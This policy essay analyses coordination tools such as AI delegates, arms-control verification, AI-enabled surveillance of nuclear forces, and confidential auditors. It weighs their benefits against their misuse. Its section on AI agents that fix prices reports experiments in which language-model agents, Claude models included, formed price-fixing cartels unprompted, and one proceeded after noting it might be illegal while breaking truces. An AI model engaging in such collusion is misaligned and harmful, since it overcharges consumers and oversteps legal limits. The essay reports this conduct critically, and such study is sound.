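Warnings don't help much if the recipient can't act on them. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI reviewer that warned buyers when a used-car seller was concealing a defect. In one pairing of a weaker buyer with a stronger seller, the warnings raised the share of talks that ended without a deal from about 8 to 41 percent. The weakest buyers still accepted a deal more than half the time when they faced the strongest seller. The reviewer could also read the seller's private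 reasoning, which no rival government would allow. Walking away from a treaty is only a partial success, so a reviewer should also be able to suggest better wording.

**Human ratification** means that no agreement takes effect until people approve it. Project Deal's agents closed deals without asking anyone, and Anthropic says people shouldn't use agents this way in the real world. 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), relaying a report in the Financial Times, says Anthropic has been considering how often agents should consult their users. Anthropic has also explored signed documents that would confirm an agent's task and the rules it must follow.

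Ratification should stop an AI delegate from giving away something its government has ruled out. It is much less likely to reveal that a better delegate would have got a better deal. It also takes time, and a small ministry has fewer people to read each draft. Limiting the treaty's length might help the weaker side more than a slightly better model would, because a bad term is harder to hide in 20 pages than in 400.

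None of these remedies would do much to stop a government from using a better agent to make coercive threats, or to commit irreversibly to a demand before the other side can do the same.

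## When one state can see more than its rivals

A government with a weak negotiating agent may get a poor deal. It could lose far more if a rival has much better surveillance, because the rival may learn where the government's missiles are or which of its defenses don't work. Tools for checking compliance with agreements also reveal some of this information, so a state can have good reasons to refuse them even if it intends to comply.

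### Enough to deter cheating, too little to help an attacker

An arms race is expensive, and two rivals should usually be able to find an agreement that gives them the same result for less money. They rarely do, and the common explanation is that they fear secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this explanation is incomplete. A state can prove that it isn't cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but it refuses because the inspectors would see other things too.

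Monitoring therefore has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, without revealing so much that the monitoring side would rather use the information to attack or race. If inspections can't do both, there is no agreement that both sides would keep.

In the original game between A and B, where each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, B has to detect at least a third of A's cheating in time. There is also an upper limit if B's inspections reveal secrets that would help B in an open race. Suppose the secrets are worth *s* to B if its inspections are thorough enough to detect all cheating, and proportionally less if they detect less. If B detects a share *q* of cheating, it can end the agreement at any time and expect 1 + *sq* from the race that follows. B will keep the agreement only if that is no more than 3, so *q* can't be higher than 2/*s*.

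| Value of the secrets (*s*) | Most detection A can safely allow | Agreement if racing alone is worth 4 (33% needed) | Agreement if racing alone is worth 10 (78% needed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | Possible | Possible |
| 4 | 50% | Possible | Impossible |
| 8 | 25% | Impossible | Impossible |

This version leaves out side payments, which Coe and Vaynman allow. In their model, the agreement must be worth at least as much as the two sides could get in total from their best ways of breaking it. In an appendix, they reach the same main results when both sides can arm and be monitored.

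If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, an agreement would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. If racing alone were worth 100, for example, B would need to detect 98 percent of cheating, which it could do with enough inspectors. Coe and Vaynman prove the equivalent for their own model and call it counterintuitive.

The faster A can finish a secret project, the better B must be at detecting it. If the project takes a year, B can catch a third of such projects in time with a 3.3 percent chance of noticing in any given month. If AI shortens the project to three months, B needs a 12.6 percent chance each month to catch the same share, which probably means more intrusive inspections.

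The most inspection a state can accept at a data center depends mostly on what else is in the building. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing nuclear material, which inspectors can check at a few large plants, with a ban on making weapons from it, which could take them into military bases all over the country. A data center that serves only a chatbot company is more like the plants, but one that also runs software for the army is more like the bases.

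Iraq had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have put his life in danger. Senior American officials took his resistance as evidence that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003. Similarly, a government that keeps inspectors out of a data center may be hiding a training run, or it may only be protecting other secrets.

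Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, because spies and newspapers could easily count them, but they failed to agree on armies or aircraft. France wanted inspections, but Britain refused, partly because inspectors would have seen how low its stocks of war material had fallen. A large AI data center is about as hard to hide as a battleship under construction, but its work is as ambiguous as that of a 1930s aircraft factory, which could switch from airliners to bombers.

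### How AI could help or prevent an agreement

An ideal check would reveal only whether a state is complying. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet or American missile facility at any time, then decided it couldn't accept this itself because Soviet inspectors might learn about its stealth technology. In the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987, the Americans devised a sensor for a single factory. According to Coe and Vaynman, it showed whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted missiles. Both sides signed the treaty knowing that the sensor could miss some cheating.

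AI auditors in sealed rooms might do the same for data centers. With *s* at 8, an inspection that detects a third of A's cheating reveals secrets worth about 2.7 to B, more than the 2 that B gains by keeping the agreement. If an auditor finds the same cheating but halves *s* by passing on only brief answers, any detection rate between 33 and 50 percent will work.

But AI also lets B learn more from what it can already see, and B doesn't need A's permission for that. Let *d* be the share of cheating that B detects by its own spying, and *u* the value of the military secrets it picks up along the way. Inspections then have to supply only the rest of the detection, and an agreement is possible if

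*u* + *s*(1/3 − *d*) ≤ 2.

With *s* at 4 and no spying, the left side is 1.3, so there is room for an agreement. Suppose B then builds a system that tracks A's missile launchers very well but can't tell what A's data centers are doing. If *u* is 1.5 and *d* is only 5 percent, the left side rises to 2.6 and the agreement becomes impossible, although A has done nothing wrong and the inspections haven't changed. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman 2021) makes the general point that monitoring technology, including AI, doesn't always make arms control easier, because states have to weigh the useful information against the harmful.

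Choosing what to monitor can help. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries agree in advance on warning signs that would trigger a slowdown, and make cheating detectable and damaging enough to the cheater that neither has to trust the other. Checking for some of these signs would expose much more than checking for others. B can learn something about a sudden growth in A's computing power without entering A's buildings, but somebody has to look inside A's laboratories to find out how much of its AI research is automated, or whether its models try to manipulate their tests. It would be sensible to start with computing power because monitoring it exposes less.

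An article in War on the Rocks that applies this theory to AI argues that some Cold War agreements rested partly on each side accepting that it was vulnerable to the other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no similar reason for restraint. In the game, the prospect of such a monopoly makes racing alone very valuable. If that value is 100, full inspection must not reveal secrets worth more than about 2, so the tools would have to detect cheating almost perfectly while revealing almost nothing else.

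### Finding an opponent's nuclear forces

The most dangerous secrets are the locations of nuclear weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, a state's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. In an interview with Rodriguez, Nikita Lalwani explains that a first strike is suicidal as long as both sides have this capability, which also limits how far the United States can impose its wishes on nuclear-armed rivals. A state that could find and destroy all of a rival's weapons would escape that limit.

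Part of the threat comes from accuracy. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (International Security, 2017) that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. If the shots are independent, an attacker needed 49 warheads to be 99 percent sure of destroying one silo in 1985 and needs two now. Lieber and Press expect the gap between stronger and weaker nuclear states to widen, and they think further nuclear cuts could be dangerous because they leave an attacker fewer targets.

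AI matters more for weapons that survive by hiding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones could follow mobile launchers while algorithms combine data from many sensors almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines.

To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker has to find nearly all of its rival's weapons at once. If a system has a 95 percent chance of locating each of 100 launchers, it will miss five on average, and its chance of finding them all is less than 1 percent. With a 99 percent chance for each launcher, it would still find them all only 37 percent of the time. Horowitz notes that launchers keep moving while the attacker passes on their positions and its missiles are in the air. At 40 kilometers per hour, a launcher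 covers almost 7 kilometers in ten minutes. Small underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate, so tracking submarines with them would require a huge number of sensors and better batteries and electronics.

In a 2018 letter published by the American Physical Society, critics objected that Lieber and Press had never properly compared progress in finding weapons with progress in hiding them. Drones can also serve as decoys, and jamming or anti-satellite weapons can blind sensors. The objection applies to AI too, as long as both sides have it. If only the attacker has good AI, the comparison looks worse for the side hiding its weapons.

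*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that strikes to destroy a rival's nuclear forces have been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s. A state with a large lead could then afford radar satellites that search for submarine wakes, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that survived.

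Pimpale's arithmetic is weaker than it looks because it relies on a hundredfold saving. In his illustration, a missile costs $1 million and AI cuts the cost of an interceptor from $10 million to $100,000. A tenfold saving would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and even that may be too much to expect. At the two rocket companies he examines, production takes up 31 to 51 percent of spending, so if research, engineering and administration were all free, total costs would fall by only about 50 to 70 percent. He replies in effect that production includes a lot of office work and overpriced components, which is true, but AI would still have to cut production costs by two thirds or more to reach a tenfold saving.

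### Fear of falling behind

A gap in what states can see can be dangerous long before any state could carry out a disarming strike. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how states that fear for their weapons move toward hair-trigger alert, which forces them to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. For example, a warning system might produce one serious false alarm every ten years. If leaders would launch by mistake after 1 percent of such alarms when they have time to think, and after 5 percent when they are rushed, then rushing them raises the chance of an accidental nuclear war from 1 to 5 percent per decade.

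Horowitz expects states to take fewer risks with AI if they are confident their nuclear forces would survive an attack. Those with less confidence have more reason to automate their warning systems or let local commanders launch. In 1983, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a computer's report of an American attack was false. A frightened state that trusted its software too much might have nobody in place to catch such an error.

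Other arguments are reassuring. Armed forces want their weapons to work, and leaders don't like to give up control of them. Faster detection of real launches could also give leaders more time to think. Horowitz considers both views plausible and says the evidence can't settle which is right, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is at such an early stage. But his conclusion suggests that states with small or vulnerable arsenals are the most worrying.

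A state that is falling behind may also act while it still can. Pimpale lists its options, from building more missiles to sabotaging the leader's training runs, and notes that sabotage works only if it comes early. A treaty would be better, but he doubts the leader would have a reason to sign one. That doubt seems too strong, because a frightened rival's missiles on hair-trigger alert endanger the leader too. The leader could gain from limiting its own tracking systems if the rival took its forces off alert in return.

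The gap also makes the tools themselves suspect. If B offers A a monitoring system, A has to consider whether it contains a back door. Suppose a back door would lower A's payoff by 10. Since A gets 3 from the agreement and 1 from a race, it should refuse if it thinks the chance of a back door is above 20 percent. If the back door could expose A's nuclear forces and lower its payoff by 100, A should refuse if it thinks the chance is above 2 percent. Testing the system first would help, but A can't be sure its tests will find a flaw if B has the better hacking models.

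*If you can't trust then verify*, a post about verification hardware, says that relying on chips both sides trust probably won't work, because each side fears that the other's spies would tamper with a shared design. Each would trust only chips made at home. The post therefore favors physical inspection and Cankaya's optical splitters.

### When one-sided spying makes agreements possible

In 1964, the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on strategic weapons, but similar talks produced the first SALT agreement in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to satellites, which had become good enough for each side to count the other's missiles without sending inspectors. Satellites raised *d* a great deal and *u* only a little. For example, with *s* at 8, inspections alone would reveal too much. If a satellite detects 20 percent of cheating and gives away secrets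 worth 0.5, the total exposure falls from 2.7 to about 1.6, and an agreement becomes possible.

Allowing the photographs was fairly safe because knowing where a silo was didn't make it easy to destroy. If Lieber and Press are right about accuracy, the same photograph would help an attacker more today than it would have in 1972.

*Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) looked for a wider effect in data on satellites and military disputes from 1950 to 2010. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, Early and Gartzke write that satellites make surprise attacks harder and appear to have contributed to peace. This is plausible, but the countries that could afford spy satellites differed from the rest in many other ways.

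*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that satellites ended the shortage of intelligence that both superpowers had suffered in the early Cold War. But from 1960 until 1962, only the United States had working spy satellites. Their pictures reassured Washington by showing that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than many Americans had feared. In October 1961 the Pentagon announced how far ahead the United States was, and some historians think this humiliation was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. A state that can see more than its rival may therefore do better not to reveal what it sees.

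AI that counts data centers from space would probably have a good effect, while AI that finds submarines would probably have a bad one. But much of the same image-analysis software could do both, and a state can't tell which its rival is using it for.

### How large the gap is in 2026

Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best general-purpose model anyone can download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. So any state with enough computing power can run a model nearly as good as the best ones for sale, though it will be further behind in hacking, the skill most useful for breaking into a rival's monitoring tools.

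Governments may be further apart than these figures suggest, because the leading American laboratories have stronger models that they haven't released. A June 2026 executive order also called for a voluntary arrangement that gives the US government access to top models up to 30 days early, which by itself could extend a three-month lead to four.

Surveillance also requires much more than a good language model. Tracking submarines, for example, takes satellites, underwater sensors and years of secret recordings. A country could download Kimi and still be a decade behind the United States in submarine tracking. Most states will be further behind in equipment and data than in models.

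Governments can also change who has access very quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. The models returned on July 1. A foreign inspectorate that relied on them for audits would have lost access to them for 19 days, long enough for someone to hide something. Inspectorates would be wise to keep an open model as a backup, even if it is slightly worse.

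American policy may widen the gap on purpose. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026) recommends both investing in verification technology and extending the American lead over China. A government can pursue both, but a longer lead gives China more reason to suspect any monitoring tool from the United States.

### What rivals could share

States could reduce the gap in monitoring tools by developing or using some of them together. Every arrangement would leak something, and each needs consent from different people:

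| Arrangement | What could leak | Who would have to consent |
|---|---|---|
| Joint research on verification | Weak points in the methods, and some knowledge of each side's chips and data centers | Both governments for sensitive work, and the researchers' employers |
| Open designs | Flaws that a cheat could exploit | The designers and their funders, and their government if export rules apply |
| A data center in a neutral country | The models, code and records that each side sends there | Both rivals, the host country, the owners of the data, and any country that controls exports of the chips |
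| Giving a rival finished technology | How the technology works, and perhaps how to defeat it | The giver's government and armed forces, and a recipient willing to rely on it |

**Joint research** has the most recent support. On November 24, 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers. It discusses how to turn broad aims into checkable claims, and groups verification methods by whether they rely on oversight, proofs or infrastructure. Shih and colleagues say that the methods differ in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and contact with the authorities. Scholars can write such a paper without giving away secrets, but testing the methods on real hardware would show each side's engineers how the other runs its data centers.

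*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) examines whether joint safety research could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm. It concludes that verification is one of the more suitable subjects. That seems right, since knowing how to check a computation does little to help anyone train a better model. The main danger is that one side's researchers find a flaw and keep it to themselves. Joint red-teaming reduces this risk only if both teams are good enough to find the same flaws, so a large gap in hacking ability would be a problem here too.

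*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most leading companies in both countries probably already understand the industry's general technical trends, so publishing figures on them wouldn't change the balance between the two countries. Joint projects could start with measurements like these and add real hardware later.

**Open designs** require the least agreement. If a designer publishes the plans for a network tap, A and B can each build their own and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's factory. Cheats can study the plans too, but a device that is safe only while its design is secret is a poor basis for a treaty. There is also interest in China, where *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, written by Dong for Tsinghua University, argues for cryptographic proofs that outsiders can check.

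An open design for a network tap helps everyone check an agreement, but openness is a bad idea for tools that locate things like missile launchers. An open tracking system would narrow the gap in what states can see by making all their launchers easier to find, and the states with the fewest launchers would suffer most.

**Neutral hosting** would give both sides access to the same machine, perhaps in a shared data center like the one Harack and colleagues propose. In principle, a third party that reports only whether a state is complying removes the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman say this may fail in practice because a state may doubt that the third party would expose the other side's cheating, or fear that spies will infiltrate it, as American spies reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq. A shared data center would be a more attractive target than a team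 of inspectors because it would hold both sides' secrets.

The number of people who must agree is also a problem. An American veto would be hard to avoid if the center used American chips, and after June 2026 nobody can assume Washington would leave an export license in place during a dispute. Using chips from several countries would help, but then each side would have to inspect equipment it doesn't know well.

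Past offers to share technology have mostly failed to convince the other side. In 1955, President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which American and Soviet planes could photograph each other's territory. Moscow refused. Both countries would have had the same rights, but another article in War on the Rocks calls the plan an intelligence windfall for the United States, because Soviet security depended on hiding how weak the country was.

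At the Reykjavik summit in 1986, Ronald Reagan offered to share his planned missile defenses with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev replied that he couldn't take the offer seriously when the United States wouldn't even share milking machines. China could raise a similar objection today if Washington offered it a monitoring system while restricting its access to chips.

Open Skies eventually became a treaty, which NATO and former Warsaw Pact members signed in 1992. It limited how sharp the pictures could be, required sensors that any member could buy, and let all members obtain the pictures from every flight. Small countries without satellites therefore got the same pictures as the United States. The treaty worked for almost two decades after it took effect in 2002, until the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Similar rules for AI monitoring could limit how much detail a tool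 reports and give every member the same version of the tool and the same results.

A state can also agree to inspections suddenly after years of refusing them. The Soviet Union accepted inspections in the second round of the missile talks, after Gorbachev had taken power. According to Coe and Vaynman, the political leadership had concluded that the military was resisting inspections mainly to hide its own waste and incompetence. Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* finds more broadly that uncertainty after a change of leader can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's summary. If a change like that comes to Washington or Beijing, it will help to have ready a tested design that both sides have already examined.

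## Harmful coordination, and which tools to favor

Rivals who share their tools fairly may still use them against everyone else. Two companies that want to fix prices are in much the same position as two states that want to stop racing, so a tool that helps the states trust each other can help the companies too. The difference is that a treaty on AI training should make outsiders safer, while a cartel overcharges them.

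### Why secrecy makes misuse easier

A member of a price-fixing cartel can't easily tell whether the others are giving secret discounts, because it can't read their invoices. A confidential AI auditor could read every member's invoices and report only whether anyone had cheated. The same kind of auditor might be used to check compliance with a limit on training runs.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four sellers each earn 0.20 per round if they all charge the monopoly price and 0.08 if they compete. A seller that undercuts the other three earns 0.34. By the same arithmetic as in the game between A and B, undercutting earns less than keeping to the monopoly price if the others catch at least 54 percent of it in time, so an auditor could miss almost half of the undercutting and still hold the cartel together.

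For coup plotters, the problem is finding each other. If each person they approach has a 5 percent chance of reporting them, they have a 60 percent chance of staying secret after approaching 10 people, but only an 8 percent chance after approaching 50. A confidential matching service that revealed names only after enough people had signed up would remove much of that risk. It would do the same for dissidents under a dictator, and the software couldn't distinguish them from coup plotters.

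Forethought's 2026 sketches of coordination technology warn that such tools could aid price-setting, crime rings and coup plots, and that confidential tools are particularly open to this abuse. In a matching service, widely available data would help states and companies spy on people, while completely private data would help criminals. Forethought isn't sure how to resolve this tradeoff.

An intermediary with much simpler software has already faced a federal lawsuit. RealPage recommends rents to landlords, and the Justice Department alleged that it based them on confidential data from competing landlords and included features to limit price cuts. RealPage settled in November 2025 and accepted three years of monitoring, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting to settle DOJ rental price fixing* (2025). The proposed judgment also restricts its use of competitors' data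 and stops it from hosting discussions of pricing strategy. Forethought's neutral mediator would collect secrets from each side and suggest terms that suit them all, which is similar to what RealPage allegedly did. RealPage's recommendations could have harmed tenants, who weren't involved in making them.

### AI agents that fix prices

AI agents can also keep prices high without any such intermediary. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. The agents didn't know how demand worked and had to learn from their own sales and profits. The "patient" ones had instructions to maximize profit over a long period:

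| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Collusion worked best among a few patient sellers who could all see each other's prices. Unfortunately, treaties also work best among a few patient parties who can see what the others are doing, and verification tools help make those actions visible.

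Lee tested whether sellers collude less when they use different companies' models. He filled his four-seller market with various mixes of Claude, Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek, each in a cheap version with little or no reasoning, and ran every mix 20 times for 200 rounds. The agents couldn't communicate. When all four ran on Claude, they captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from perfect collusion. Gemini agents got 72 percent and DeepSeek agents 24 percent. GPT agents got none of it, but their customers didn't benefit, because prices drifted above the monopoly level.

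Mixed markets were not significantly less collusive on average. A market with two Gemini and two Claude agents reached 92 percent, although a market with one agent of each kind reached only 2 percent. Gemini agents tended to open with the highest price, then earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek agents that settled slightly below it. A regulator who fined whoever led prices up might therefore punish a seller that gained relatively little.

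Agents that can talk to each other collude more openly. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), between three and eight agents with a private channel had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without the channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public board. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that began raising prices together, with one going first and the others following. In a second experiment, the agents formed a cartel at the start, although nobody had told them to cooperate.

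More capable models don't seem to be reliably better behaved. Andon Labs tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. Its *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 for the earlier Opus 4.8. In a similar test, Claude Opus 5 noticed that price-fixing could be illegal, then moved toward it anyway. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it also broke 11 truces across all the runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi one. Cartels like these fail partly because members can't trust each other, so a good verification tool might make them last.

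These markets are artificial, and the agents were usually told to make money and given little else to consider. The evidence on remedies is also mixed. Lee cites a study in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a simple ban in the agents' instructions didn't, whereas Keppo and colleagues found that instructions to avoid collusion did affect their agents.

The information agents receive may matter as much as their instructions. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they set a price every round using a full history that included their rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing only occasionally, using summaries of their own profits, moved toward competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. But when the two designs met, prices could stay above cost, so a company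 can't make the market competitive just by choosing the second design for itself.

### When a safety agreement looks like a cartel

In the United States, the antitrust issues that Penington raised about a coordinated slowdown come under the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits of many such agreements against their harms, but they usually treat a plain agreement to limit output as illegal whatever the reason for it. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) thinks a coordinated pause might count as such an agreement to limit output.

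A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it, tell each other when a model fails a safety test, and check that everyone has stopped. These steps would also help a prosecutor prove an agreement. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself, but then a pause would achieve little. He considers it more defensible for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Even then, one company's failed test would stop another company's work.

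Arguing that the pause was for safety may not protect a company in court. An association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by saying that price competition would endanger the public, and the Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Catastrophic AI risk is a stronger justification than the engineers had, and Felstead allows that a court might be more sympathetic. But a company that lost could owe its customers three times their losses, so its lawyers have good reason to advise against taking the risk.

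The law may already be discouraging much smaller kinds of cooperation. According to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify foreign companies copying their models, and hadn't discussed how to stop the copying. The article was written by people who helped develop a bill on the subject, so they have a reason to stress the legal obstacle, though they accept that competition and personal rivalries also get in the way.

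The US government has given companies mixed signals about collaborating with competitors. It withdrew its general guidelines on the subject in late 2024 and began an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reported that in April the acting head of antitrust enforcement, Omeed Assefi, warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating. The Mercatus Center welcomed the inquiry and suggested asking whether a collaboration hurts consumers, for example by restricting output or suppressing innovation. That test is sensible for most industries, but a pause on dangerous AI restricts output and innovation on purpose.

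On July 23, 2026, one senator and one representative from each party introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). It would protect companies that share information or coordinate delays to address certain serious risks, including help with biological weapons and loss of the ability to oversee or switch off an AI. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. In court, they would have to prove they acted in good faith and only to address those risks. The bill would not protect fixing prices, dividing up markets or exchanging price information.

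Proving that safety was the only purpose could be hard, since almost any delay also affects profits. A company that releases nothing new for six months saves money on training and can keep selling its old model without competition from a better one. The bill also changes only American law, and other jurisdictions have their own rules against cartels. Still, advance notice to a public authority is a good way to separate safety pauses from cartels, because a safety pause, unlike a secret cartel, can still work after it is disclosed.

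### Forethought's case for "defense-favoured" tools

Forethought wants people to choose "defense-favoured" versions of coordination technology rather than speed up the technology in general. These versions are more useful to those protecting society than to those trying to exploit it. Forethought gives three main reasons to work on the technology despite the dangers: the benefits could be very large, somebody will build it anyway, and some versions seem robustly good.

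**The benefits could be very large.** Preventing an AI catastrophe through an agreement would outweigh the harm from a lot of price-fixing, though perhaps not the harm from a permanent dictatorship. But the harms may come first. Forethought itself expects businesses to adopt these tools before diplomats do, and expects that wealthy users may gain most by default. If companies get a negotiation tool in 2027 and foreign ministries get it in 2030, companies could use it to form cartels for three years before governments could use it to negotiate a treaty.

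Forethought also hopes that better coordination will help the rest of society defend itself against conspiracies. This is plausible for tools that make communication easier. Five conspirators form only 10 pairs who need to understand each other, while 1,000 citizens form almost 500,000, so the citizens gain more from a tool that can process what everyone says. The same reasoning doesn't apply to tools that supply secrecy and trust, because conspirators can already talk to each other but lack a way to rely on each other.

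The claim that somebody will build a coordination tool anyway is probably true of AI delegates, which companies already use, but much less true of equipment for verifying treaties, which the market has largely ignored. So it is strongest as an argument for the tools that least need a charity's money. It is also a better reason to influence a tool's design than to speed up its development, because faster development brings the harms forward too.

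Influence over the design also has limits, because early developers can't do much to stop a competent criminal. A cartel won't choose a tool that reports price-fixing, and it can build its own from an open model. Safe defaults should still help, since most price-fixing by AI agents may come from companies that installed an available product and never intended to fix prices. Early developers can also give regulators an example to copy.

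**Some coordination tools seem robustly good.** Forethought's examples are open facilitation of group decisions and "charter tech", software that analyzes a constitution or a set of company rules and predicts how people might abuse them. The first is convincing because it is hard to plot in a discussion that outsiders can read. Charter tech is riskier because a would-be dictator could exploit the same loopholes it helps a legislature find and close. Forethought wants everybody to have it for this reason. Even then, a dictator needs only one loophole and may have years to use it before the legislature can amend the constitution.

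But openness rules out much of what rival states need, such as discussing their real priorities in private and proving compliance without revealing secrets. Another way to make a tool safe is to make it narrow. A network tap can help show that a data center isn't training a model, but it is almost useless for fixing rents or recruiting officers.

Forethought says it isn't yet confident which parts of the field are best and hasn't seen convincing analysis from anyone else.

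### Who controls the trusted center

Buterin would also require that a defensive tool not give more power to a central authority. Confidential monitoring can easily break this rule. If one organization audits every leading AI company, it will know which is ahead, where each is vulnerable and what they are all planning. Whoever controls that organization could favor one company or blackmail the others, and confidentiality would make the abuse hard for outsiders to see.

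In *d/acc*, Buterin notes that people will often share sensitive information only if they are confident it has a single use, and he favors cryptography that lets computers work on data without exposing it. For an AI treaty, this suggests something like Cankaya's sealed room. Such a system removes the risk that a trusted center will abuse what it knows, but it also leaves nobody in the middle who could notice that the users are running a cartel, so their abuses are harder to stop.

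Spreading power among several authorities doesn't completely solve the problem either. With Buterin's hardware lock, any one of the three international bodies could shut AI down by refusing to sign. Requiring only two of the three signatures would remove that veto, but two bodies could then keep AI running over the third's objections.

One compromise would be for an auditor's operator to publish the names of its clients and exactly what it checks, while keeping everything it reads secret. Two states that have signed a public treaty on training runs would lose little by this, but a cartel would have to disclose that it was monitoring its members' discounts. Publishing the checks could also reveal that a treaty's auditor had started collecting information outside the treaty. The rule wouldn't stop people who run their own auditor, and some legitimate talks have to stay secret for a while, but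 it would make large commercial services much harder to misuse.

### Four questions about each tool

Outside support for a tool is easier to justify if the market won't build it and it needs a long lead time. It is harder to justify if the tool is easy to misuse or if unequal access to it would do a lot of damage. Entries marked with an asterisk rest mainly on judgment. The others rest on experiments, existing use or published estimates, although reducing that evidence to one word still takes some judgment.

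| Tool | Would the market build it? | Lead time | How easy is misuse? | Harm from an access gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute verification, such as network taps and memory wipes | No. Very few engineers work on it | Long. Estimates run to several years of serious effort | Hard, because it does one narrow job* | Small if the designs are open* |
| Confidential AI auditors | Partly. Companies would pay for audits, but not for treaty-grade security* | Long. They need trusted hardware and resistance to forgery* | Easy. They could police a cartel* | Large. The weaker side could lose its secrets* |
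| AI delegates and private mediators | Yes. Companies already use delegates with suppliers | Short in business, long in diplomacy* | Easy. Agents with a private channel fix prices in tests | Medium. Stronger agents often get better terms, and weaker parties may refuse to take part |
| Open group facilitation | Partly. Large public discussions have no obvious customer* | Short. It has worked with groups of citizens | Hard if outsiders can read the discussion* | Small, because the group shares one tool* |
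| Forecasting systems | Yes. Several companies have built them | Short for general questions, long for joint use by rivals* | Medium. They help people plan harmful projects too* | Medium. A private forecast is an advantage* |
| Fact-checks that both sides rate | Partly. X has them, but rival governments are a tiny market* | Short on social media, long between governments* | Medium. The same methods could polish propaganda* | Small if the results are public* |
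| Satellite and open-source intelligence | Yes. Governments and armed forces will pay* | Short for basic analysis, long for tracking hidden weapons* | Easy. A state could turn it on its own citizens* | Very large. It could help expose a rival's nuclear forces |

Compute verification does best of these tools because the market neglects it, work on it has to start early, and it is hard to turn against the public. Its risk of misuse scores low only if it stays narrow. If a government added a way to switch off particular customers' chips, the same system could become a means of political control.

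Open facilitation is also attractive, but mainly for parties that can negotiate in public. It might help a country decide what it wants from an AI treaty before its diplomats negotiate privately. Jointly approved fact-checks could help there too.

AI auditors are the hardest tools to decide about. They could be very valuable, and the market probably won't make them secure enough for treaties, but they are also what a cartel would most like to have. People who think an AI race is far more dangerous than a coup will want to build them anyway, while those who think the reverse may prefer to wait until there are rules about who can use them. Developers could reduce the disagreement by starting with auditors that answer only a short public list of questions about AI training, since these would be much less useful to a cartel for checking whether its members are giving discounts.

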